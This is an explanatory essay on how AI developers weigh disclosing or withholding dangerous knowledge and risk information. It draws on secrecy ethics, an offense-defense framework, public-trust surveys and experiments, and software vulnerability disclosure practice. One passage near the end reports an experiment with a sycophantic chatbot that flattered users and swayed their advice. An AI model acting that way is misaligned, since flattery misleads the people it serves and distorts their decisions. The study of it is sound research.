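# Openness or withholding: how AI developers handle dangerous knowledge and what it does to public trust

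## What openness, withholding and public trust mean

AI developers, the companies and research groups that build artificial intelligence systems, have a growing amount of knowledge that could do harm if it spread. Openness means sharing that knowledge with the public. Withholding means deliberately keeping knowledge, or access to it, from the public, whether the developer announces this or conceals it. Scientists, lawyers and philosophers argued over the same choice long before AI, in nuclear physics, virology, locksmithing and the secret services, and much of the AI debate borrows from those arguments.

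Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a way to break into a program that thousands of hospitals run. The developer has to decide whom to tell: the program's maker, the hospitals, a government agency, rival developers or everyone. It also has to decide how much to tell, since a bare warning helps an intruder less than a description of the flaw, and a description helps less than working attack code. It has to decide when to tell them, because the maker needs weeks to write a fix, the hospitals need longer to install it, and anyone else who learns of the flaw in the meantime can use it. Finally, it has to decide whether to tell the public that its model can find such flaws.

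### Dangerous knowledge and risk information

The most consequential thing a developer can share is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. When a developer offers them for download (open weights), anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Developers also hold methods, such as training techniques and ways of attacking a system, and findings, such as a new flaw in a widely used program. Users can also learn a dangerous procedure from a chatbot's answers without ever seeing its weights. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards (training, filters and account checks). Developers also have information about their own products, including test results, incidents and safeguard failures. They report some of this in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, capabilities and risks.

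Dangerous knowledge is information that would help someone cause serious harm, such as a working attack method or the weights of a model that can devise one. Risk information is information about how dangerous a developer's models or practices are. In the hospital case, the steps for breaking into the program are dangerous knowledge. The risk information is that the model broke in, how many attempts it needed and which safeguards were switched on, and this would give an attacker little help. Some information is both. Naming the type of flaw helps attackers find it, and a full account of how a tester defeated a safeguard is a set of instructions for defeating it. But most risk information is clearly not dangerous knowledge, and developers have different motives for withholding it. A developer may hide an attack method to protect hospitals, but its motive for hiding a bad test result is more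 likely to be protecting its sales or avoiding regulation.

Several arrangements fall between full publication and silence. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. In staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions, while watching for misuse. Tiered access gives fuller information or stronger capabilities only to vetted people or organisations. Debates over all three focus on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information.

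Withholding information is different from deceiving people. The philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote *Lying* (1978) and *Secrets* (1982), defines keeping a secret as intentionally preventing someone from getting information or evidence of it. In passages excerpted in Lee's *Bok: Secrets vs. Lies*, she holds that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. However, Kirkus Reviews (1982) quoted her judgement that secret practices protect some people's liberty while impairing that of others, and that they tend to spread and invite abuse.

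### Trust and trustworthiness

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a developer whose conduct they cannot check for themselves. Trustworthiness is the developer's actual competence, honesty and reliability, whether or not people believe in them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that public debate confuses the two. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she rejected the popular aim of increasing trust, pointing out that the people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. She wants people to trust only the trustworthy.

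O'Neill (2013) wrote in *How to trust intelligently* that trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest. On this account, people trust someone for something in particular. A hospital might sensibly rely on a developer's skill at finding flaws while doubting its explanation of why a safety report came out late. A single figure for "trust in AI companies" combines these judgements, and a rise in it could be good or bad depending on whether the companies deserve more trust.

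Publishing more information does not secure well-placed trust. The BBC essay *A Point of View*, on whether trust or trustworthiness comes first, points out that many people will never find the information, others will find it obscure, and some will be unable to judge whether to believe it. A long technical system card has all of these problems. Conduct is often better evidence. In the essay's example, a shop takes back unwanted purchases with no questions asked, a policy that would be expensive if its goods were bad. A developer takes a similar risk when it lets outside testers publish whatever they find. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* says that a good audit can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness, and so can give people reasons to refuse trust as well as to give it.

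When a developer withholds information, people lose some of the evidence they need to judge whether it deserves trust. This makes them more likely to rely on a careless developer or to refuse to rely on a careful one. But publishing dangerous knowledge is weak evidence of trustworthiness. A developer that posts a working attack on hospital software is candid but quite possibly incompetent. Disclosures about risk bear most directly on whether a developer deserves trust, though surveys and experiments are needed to tell whether they also raise trust.

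In *School for Scandal*, a 1990 address, Bok described trust as a fragile social resource that people can pollute cumulatively, as they can air or water. She was speaking about American politics after Vietnam, Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, and observed that citizens who have experienced enough deception suspect even the most honest politicians. If the same is true of AI developers, a company that conceals an incident makes its competitors' true reports less credible, and does not bear all of that harm itself.

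### The general case for each side

Much of the argument for openness comes from writing about governments. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that people in democratic societies have a basic right to know what their government is doing and why, and that there should be a strong presumption in favour of openness. He cited Amartya Sen's argument that famines do not occur in societies with a free press. Famines usually happen because poor people cannot get food, rather than because there is too little of it, and once newspapers have exposed this, a government's failure to act becomes intolerable. The right to know applies only partly to AI developers, because most are private companies that do not answer to voters and can legally keep trade secrets. It applies most strongly where a product endangers people who never chose to use it.

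A more practical argument for openness is that it lets outsiders check decisions, and it applies to companies with little adjustment. The legal scholar David Pozen argued in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) that officials who decide in secret, without other people's input and oversight, tend to make worse and more self-interested decisions. He also separated two kinds of expertise that defenders of secrecy often confuse. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may know better than anyone how early disclosure about a virus would affect public health, but it has no special skill in weighing that effect against everything else people care about. If it tells nobody, it has assumed sole authority over the question. A developer that keeps a finding entirely to itself is in the same position. Its engineers can estimate how easily someone could exploit a flaw, but their training doesn't equip them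 to decide for the hospitals how much risk the hospitals should run unknowingly.

Defenders also need information, because people cannot fix a flaw they do not know about, and outsiders often notice flaws that insiders have missed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open source software with minefields. Publishing a program's code brings in programmers who find and repair its faults, whereas an army that published the location of its mines would learn little from the responses.

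Another fear is that secrecy concentrates power. In Pozen's account, secrecy lets the branch of government that controls the most sensitive information increase its power over the others, which may never learn enough to object. A developer that alone holds a powerful attack method, or alone can use the model that found it, has an advantage over everyone else that nobody granted it. A reviewer of Bok's book in the London Review of Books wrote that nearly everyone in power wants to keep things secret, which is a reason to discount their assurances that a particular secret is necessary.

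The first argument for withholding is that it protects third parties. The patients in the hospital example gain little from reading about the flaw and could lose a great deal if an extortionist reads about it. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds something can still publish it later. This is some reason to wait when the facts are unclear, though waiting has its own risk if attackers already know the flaw and the hospitals do not. Attackers can also act faster than defenders. An attacker needs one method that works on one unprotected target and can start on the day of publication, while defenders have to devise a fix and get it to every target. Some people add that openness about methods speeds up races between developers.

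Small disclosures can matter too. Intelligence agencies practice what Pozen calls mosaic-making, in which an analyst combines individually harmless pieces of information until they reveal the whole picture. A developer might therefore refuse to give even the outline of a finding. Pozen grants that the danger is real but objects that this reasoning sets no limit on what can be withheld, since almost any fact could be the piece someone is missing. He also objects that it prevents citizens and allies from combining the pieces for good ends.

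### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

These considerations do not settle whether openness or withholding is better in a given case. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to break that question into parts. They borrowed the offense-defense balance from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending. They applied it to a piece of knowledge by asking whether disclosing the knowledge helps those who would misuse it more than it helps those who would prevent the misuse.

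On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider "counterfactual possession", which is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publication adds little harm. They exclude the common argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasoned this way, all of them would publish. In their view, researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is demanding for a developer in a competitive industry, where one company's restraint may achieve little unless its rivals show it too.

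Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply what they read. This depends on whether they follow and understand the research, whether the publication is enough for an attack or leaves substantial work to do, and how easily defensive knowledge can be used offensively, which is called transferability. The design of a detector, for instance, helps people who want to evade it. These factors imply that publication makes the most difference to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups, code helps less capable ones, and weights help those who could not afford to train the model. A model that can read a paper and write the missing code would extend the zone to people with less skill.

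Defenders may also know already, in which case warning them is redundant. If they do not, the benefit depends on how many people will start working on a solution after the disclosure, and on whether an effective solution exists. A superficial change might remove the weakness, or the weakness might be fundamental to the system. Detecting an attack might be enough to stop or deter it, or the attack might overwhelm any defence. The benefit also depends on how hard it is to spread the solution. The owner of a website can change its code centrally in an afternoon, whereas replacing locks or changing habits requires action from many people. The greater the possible harm, the greater the net benefit or net damage from disclosure.

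An invented example shows how the factors interact. Five criminal groups would discover an attack method unaided, and 25, including those five, could use it if someone published it. Each group with the method attempts ten attacks a year, which succeed only against unprotected targets. If nobody publishes the method, 10% of targets happen to be protected.

| Invented scenario | Groups with the method | Attempts | Targets protected | Successful attacks |
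|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 5 | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| Published; an automatic update fixes the flaw | 25 | 250 | 90% | 25 |
| Published; protection requires people to change a habit | 25 | 250 | 30% | 175 |
| Disclosed only to the maker, who sends out the update | 5 | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| Withheld, but 20 groups discover it unaided | 20 | 200 | 10% | 180 |

Publication cuts successful attacks from 45 to 25 when an automatic update protects targets, but raises them to 175 when protection depends on habit. It breaks even when 82% of targets are protected, since 18% of 250 attempts is 45. If 20 groups would have discovered the method anyway, publication does slightly better than silence even when protection depends on habit, with 175 successful attacks against 180. People who disagree about whether to publish may therefore be disagreeing about one number, such as how many attackers already know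 the method, for which neither side has good evidence. Telling only the maker results in the fewest successful attacks, provided that the maker acts on the information and the update does not reveal the method.

Fields differ in these respects. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet, and Shevlane and Dafoe think this is a reasonable argument for publishing software flaws once the maker has had time to act. Biology is harder because some viruses are difficult to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Physical locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and he said himself that the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case,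 since a centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a shelter.

The paper aims to place AI on this range, and it tentatively concludes that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. The main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening telephone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. This reasoning fits impersonation and fake text well. It fits less well when an AI model discovers an ordinary software flaw, because the older lessons of computer security apply more directly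 there.

The framework also covers only deliberate misuse, not military instability or unemployment, and it does not count the general benefits of publishing science. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves note that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. A finding that publication would harm security is therefore one input to a decision, and it has almost no bearing on risk information, most of which an attacker cannot use.

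### Secrets under a public rule

If some withholding is justified, people need a way to tell it from abuse without seeing the secret. Immanuel Kant proposed an early test in 1795. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains it, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. Passing the test does not prove that a principle is right. The test allows details to stay secret. Police would ruin a raid on the mafia by announcing its date, but they can openly defend the principle of keeping such dates secret.

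Bok applied a similar demand to deception in *Lying*, where she held that anyone who would deceive others should be able to defend their reasons in public. The political theorist Dennis Thompson turned the idea into a rule for government secrets. According to *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson held that secrecy must be necessary and must satisfy a principle of "second order publicity about first order secrecy". This means the government may hide the content of a secret if it discloses that it keeps secrets of that kind and publishes its rules for doing so. Rahul Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, quotes a fuller version that Thompson wrote with Amy Gutmann, in which the details of a policy may be secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that its details are secret. Citizens should also have a chance to decide beforehand whether the policy is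 justified and to review the details afterwards.

In the hospital case, a developer could meet this standard by publishing a policy before it finds any flaws, then announcing when it has found a serious one and is withholding the details under that policy. The policy would be to report flaws to the maker, wait a fixed number of days and then publish. When the period ended, outsiders could compare the developer's actions with its policy. They could not do this if the developer invented its reasons afterward or never mentioned the flaw.

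The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele calls a secret shallow if the people kept from it know that something is being withheld, and deep if they have no idea. People can challenge a shallow secret, demand its release or take precautions, but with a deep one they depend entirely on whoever keeps it. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. He finds that many good arguments for secrecy fail to support deep secrecy. But his account also shows that officials are drawn to deep secrecy because sometimes even a hint would defeat the purpose. For example, if only one program matches the description "software that thousands of hospitals run", announcing that something about it is being withheld might be enough to lead attackers to it.

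Sagar raises this difficulty against Gutmann and Thompson. Only the keeper of a secret has the information to judge how much harm would come from disclosing it, or from disclosing the reasons for keeping it. Citizens who want to check whether the government is acting in good faith therefore have to rely on that good faith, and the government is likely to give reasons too general to test. He notes that American governments refused for decades to publish even the total budget of the intelligence agencies, saying it would expose their sources and methods. A company's statement that it is withholding something "for safety reasons" can be just as uninformative, and companies, unlike intelligence agencies, have a commercial motive to make such statements.

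Thompson's other condition, necessity, is also a weak limit on its own. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska considers the view that secrecy is permissible once a threat passes some threshold. Defenders of the secrecy around the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, reason this way. She argues that each unforeseen threat then becomes a reason to lower the threshold, until it no longer constrains anyone. She accepts that a community may later have no reason to regret a secret, but denies that this amounts to having authorised it in advance.

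These objections apply more to relying on the keeper's word than to public rules. A rule with dates and named recipients is harder to stretch than an appeal to necessity, and people other than the keeper can check whether the keeper followed it. Those people don't have to be the general public. In one of Pozen's examples, intelligence officers are planning an assassination in deep secrecy, and telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome, because the lawyers have different duties and may object. A government already employs such people, but unless a law puts them in place, a private developer has to invite them in as outside auditors or testers with the standing to disagree.

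## What surveys and experiments show about openness and trust

### How much trust there is to lose

Few Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models. The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points. In the survey, 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology, and no other institution scored lower. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic has a stake in the subject, but the result it published is unflattering to companies like itself.

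Other polls asked different questions and also found little trust. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, while Anthropic's is about the authority to make decisions. If O'Neill is right that people trust someone for something in particular, averaging these figures would be a mistake.

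Pew asked the same question in 2024 and got the same 59%, but the total conceals movement in opposite directions.

| Little or no confidence in | All, 2024 | All, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

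Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Republicans became more confident in both the government and the companies, while Democrats became less confident in both. Both groups had access to the same corporate disclosures, so party loyalty probably explains more of the change than anything the companies published.

Low trust has not stopped people from using the products. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% over the same period, although Pew changed the wording of that question slightly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories, and finds that trust declined after October 2025 while use kept rising. Someone can rely on a chatbot for a recipe and still doubt that its maker would admit to a dangerous fault. A developer can therefore lose much of the public's trust without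 losing customers, which weakens its commercial reason to earn that trust back.

### Whom people want to judge safety

In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults which of the two they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

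In the same survey, 89% of respondents would require AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share would require independent review before deployment. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans on either measure. These questions offered only degrees of support and opposition, so people without a view had to pick one. When the survey did let people say they didn't know enough, more than half did. The 89% is therefore good evidence that few people object to publication, but weaker evidence that many would read the results.

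People were also suspicious of the companies' motives. Only 9% thought AI companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established players and blocking competition. A company that withholds a model on safety grounds can expect many people to think it is mainly serving its own interests.

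Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which more people wanted independent experts to run safety tests (72%) than wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do so. This is some support for the outside auditors and testers that Pozen's argument calls for. But the experts in the survey question were unnamed and had no record of mistakes, so real auditors might be less popular. Support for them may also be shallow. When Anthropic's respondents chose the three measures that would do most to make AI serve humanity, 47% picked legal liability for harm and 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power.

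### What people say would raise their trust

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 72% of 1,000 US adults surveyed on August 18, 2026 supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Among people who use AI every day, these figures rose to 78% and 72%. Daily users were also more likely to say that increased competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused (46%, against 33% of all respondents).

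The 55% is weak evidence that a pause would raise trust. Just Capital, which sells companies a tool for comparing their disclosures with their peers', did not draw its sample at random, so it cannot calculate a margin of error. A bigger problem is that respondents were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical slowdown with an agreed and sensible purpose. They would learn about a real one from the news, along with reports of rivals' releases and speculation about the company's motives. The survey had no comparison group without the slowdown, so it could not measure the slowdown's effect. The question was also about trust in the models, and people might come to think a model is safer without thinking better of its maker.

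The two headline figures differ by 17 points, so at least 17% of respondents supported a slowdown without expecting it to increase their trust in the company carrying it out.

People's wishes about disclosure can also conflict with their reactions to it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with no AI label, a one-line label or a detailed account of how AI had contributed. About two-thirds said they preferred the detailed version, but the study found a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in the AI-assisted articles, although not every disclosure lowered trust. Forty readers are too few to establish how large the conflict is, but the result suggests that people who want disclosure may not respond to it with more trust.

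### Frank and vague warnings

Experiments avoid some of these problems by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their responses. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines this way on more than 13,000 people, half of them Danish and half American, and published the results in 2021 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Some messages gave clear favourable, neutral or unfavourable facts about a vaccine, and others were reassuring but vague.

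Openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Openness about neutral or positive features increased support for vaccination. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that vague reassurance also lowered acceptance, reduced trust, and fed conspiracy theories. An official who glosses over side effects to get more people vaccinated may therefore reduce both vaccination and trust. Petersen argues that hesitancy caused by openness is at least based on reasons, so the authorities can answer it.

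Petersen also says that openness "ensures long-term trust". The experiments don't establish this, because they recorded people's responses to a message without following them through the months when they might have discovered that an official had misled them. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing it in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They gave 328 British adults an announcement from a government representative about how well a vaccine worked. One group heard it stated with certainty, and the other heard about the uncertainties. Everyone then received conflicting information about the vaccine's effectiveness.

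The people who had heard the confident version lost more of their intention to get vaccinated and more of their trust in the government. The difference in lost intention was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), though the interval is wide enough that the effect could be slight or fairly large. At d = 0.34, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had heard the confident version would have lost more intention about 60% of the time. Participants received the bad news within a single online experiment, but AI developers face the same sequence whenever they describe a model as safe and an incident follows.

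Frank information also has to be understandable. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of this group, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People are not always right about why they hold their opinions, so these figures deserve the same caution as Just Capital's. They still suggest that a system card that is hard to understand could lower trust in a developer.

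Admitting uncertainty does not always help. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its web page on vaccines and autism from saying clearly that there was no link to saying that a link could not be ruled out. Researchers showed nearly 3,000 Americans the old text, the new text or neither. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that readers of the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the agency less.

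The new text exaggerated the doubt, so readers arguably had good reason to trust its publisher less. But they also believed the exaggeration, which suggests that many of them had not noticed it and were put off by the uncertainty itself. A developer that overstates the danger of its models could likewise both mislead people and lose their trust. The researchers advised reporting uncertainty in proportion to the evidence.

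### When secrecy raises confidence

Secrecy does not always make people suspicious. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) found in three experiments on US foreign policy that people treat secret information as better. In one experiment, 97 participants recruited online played State Department advisers and decided whether to support foreign politicians. They knew one good thing and one bad thing about each politician. The researchers told some participants that the bad information was secret and others that the good information was. Support averaged 2.53 out of 5 when the bad information was secret and 3.01 when the good information was, according to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013).

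In another experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s on a sale of military aircraft. They rated the quality of the National Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 when they thought it had once been secret, and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* adds that the two papers argued opposite sides, so the label could influence which argument a reader found better. In the remaining experiment, people thought more highly of other people's decisions when they were based on secret information. The samples with published numbers are small, but all three experiments found effects in the same direction.

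The participants' extra confidence was unjustified, because the information was the same whichever label it carried. A partial revelation can have a similar effect. In two survey experiments, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found that hints from unnamed officials could increase support for military action, because people inferred that the policy was succeeding. This is a problem for Thompson's proposed rule that a government may keep a secret if it discloses that it is doing so. Disclosing that a secret exists lets people object, but it may also impress them. A developer that announces a discovery too dangerous to describe could gain a reputation for ability and good judgement before outsiders have checked either.

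In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick ran three survey experiments on covert action, keeping the conflict and its outcome the same while varying whether the government had hidden its involvement from the American public. People had only a weak preference for transparency and cared more about whether the operation succeeded. Respondents in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* generally disliked secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. This pattern resembles the distinction between dangerous knowledge and risk information.

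### Admissions that cost trust

The best-known experiments on disclosure and AI concern people who use AI at work. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 of them, with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work did not prevent the loss of trust.

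In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, because people see using AI as a less proper way of doing the work. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology and think AI is accurate. It appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) lists similar penalties in studies of news, but in advertising the effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It also notes that this research comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

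People who concealed their use of AI and were then exposed by someone else fared worst. How strongly this supports candour depends on how likely exposure is. If an admission lowered trust in a company by 20 points and exposure lowered it by 30, a company that cared only about its reputation would do better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure was below two in three. Outside testers, journalists and employees who report wrongdoing all make concealment riskier.

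Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies in August 2026 for nine kinds of disclosure about AI, and 498 of them made none. The most common disclosure, made by 26% of companies, was that the board oversees AI, and 119 companies disclosed only that. Only 10% published a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Salesforce, a business software company, was the only one to make all nine disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were both in the review, so each lacked at least one. However, most of the nine concern policies, management and staff, and a company could make them all without publishing any safety test results.

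*Unmitigated?* (2026) finds a similar silence among the world's largest companies, most of which publicly acknowledge no AI risks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a silent company is managing its risks well or not managing them. According to the study, companies that do disclose gain little credit and may even attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. A legal requirement to disclose might not improve how readers react to bad news, but it would prevent companies from looking better by staying silent.

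Even when a disclosure lowers trust, people may not act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flattered them and agreed too readily. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI had no significant effect on how they saw it. More explicit warnings about sycophancy or its effects slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot's morals (d = -0.18 and -0.16) and made them slightly less likely to say they would return. But the warnings had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice influenced them, and so offered little protection.

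### From vaccines and diplomacy to AI companies

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, come closest to testing trust in AI developers themselves. They gave people short descriptions of AI companies, varied the companies' characteristics and concluded that transparency and public communication increase trust. This result is compatible with Schilke and Reimann's, despite the apparent contradiction, because people may like a company better for being open and still think less of it when they learn something bad. Schilke says that what someone reveals can outweigh the credit for revealing it. A system card that reports a serious safeguard failure would presumably have both effects. Nobody appears to have measured which is larger by showing people a real developer's bad results and following their opinions afterwards.

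The vaccine findings probably apply in part to AI developers. A health agency that admits to side effects is speaking against its own recommendation, and it doesn't sell the vaccine. An AI company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful, so people could reasonably take the warning for advertising. A developer should gain more credibility by admitting failures that nobody would boast about, such as a safeguard that did not work or a report published late. The result from Batteux and colleagues is easier to apply, because it depends on later news contradicting an early assurance, which can happen to a company as easily as to a government.

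Foreign policy is a less reliable guide. Citizens generally want their own government to succeed against an adversary, which may be why they forgive secrecy when an operation works. They have no such interest in one AI company's success against another. The higher ratings for secret documents may also be partly due to the reputation of the institutions that produced them. A developer that only 15% of people trust to make decisions about AI may gain less from labeling a document secret than the National Security Council does.

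The distinction people draw between protecting sensitive information and avoiding criticism has less to do with diplomacy, so it is more likely to apply to companies. But the negotiation experiment gave participants the government's reason along with the secret, whereas a developer chooses which reason to give and can describe an embarrassing test result as sensitive.

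## How software flaws are disclosed

Computer security has the longest measured record of people choosing whether to publish dangerous knowledge or wait, and AI developers have borrowed much of its vocabulary. The choice arises when someone finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do things its users never intended. The finder can keep the flaw secret, publish it in full immediately, or tell the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the program) and publish later.

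### Secrecy, full publication and deadlines

When a flaw is kept secret, the vendor has little reason to fix it quickly. A patch costs money to write and test, and customers do not complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Users keep running the program without knowing that they should switch off a feature or disconnect a machine. Attackers learn nothing from the person who found the flaw, but any who discover it themselves can keep using it.

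In the 1990s, researchers who were tired of waiting for vendors to fix flaws began posting full details of them on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Immediate publication embarrasses a vendor into acting, and skilled users can protect themselves the same day. But attackers read the same lists, and most users have no defence until the vendor releases a patch.

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline presses the vendor to fix the flaw without giving attackers a head start. A vendor that meets the deadline can announce the flaw and the patch together, while one that misses it has to explain the delay to its customers. Attackers eventually read the details too, so users are safe only if they install the patch promptly.

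The length of the deadline matters because a vendor's customers suffer much of the damage from attacks when a patch is late. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets the deadline and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. The vendor therefore typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. A shorter deadline makes the vendor hurry, and a longer one does not always produce a better patch.

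Real vendors also respond to publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on each day that a flaw stays secret. Publication would raise this to almost 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to a little over 20. The data came from past disclosures rather than an experiment, so published flaws may have differed from those kept secret. A faster patch also doesn't guarantee fewer attacks, because attackers can use the published details before the patch arrives.

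### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero, a Google team that finds flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, sets the best-known disclosure deadline. It gives vendors 90 days to release a patch (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team publishes the technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, or on day 90 if there is no patch. Vendors can get a 14-day extension if they commit to releasing a patch within that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is only seven days.

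For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many patches took over six months during that time, and some never came. After the researchers introduced deadlines, one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

By July 29, 2025, the team had recorded 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so it counts 95.5% as fixed on time. The figure is 96.9% for flaws reported since February 2015, when the team introduced the 14-day extension. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Before the extension existed, they had fixed 169 of 204 (83%) within 90 days, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the longer deadline. Still, vendors facing a fixed deadline nearly always produced a patch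 within 104 days, much faster than the six months or more that Google's researchers had seen before.

Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw barely changes what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and anyone skilled enough to find and combine the others could probably have found another way in. Few attackers are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, able to use the report but unable to manage without it. AI models that can do the remaining work weaken this argument, because it depends on that work being difficult.

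The team has also extended its deadline when a fix was unusually hard. It did so in 10 of 2,103 cases, and allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in computer processors.

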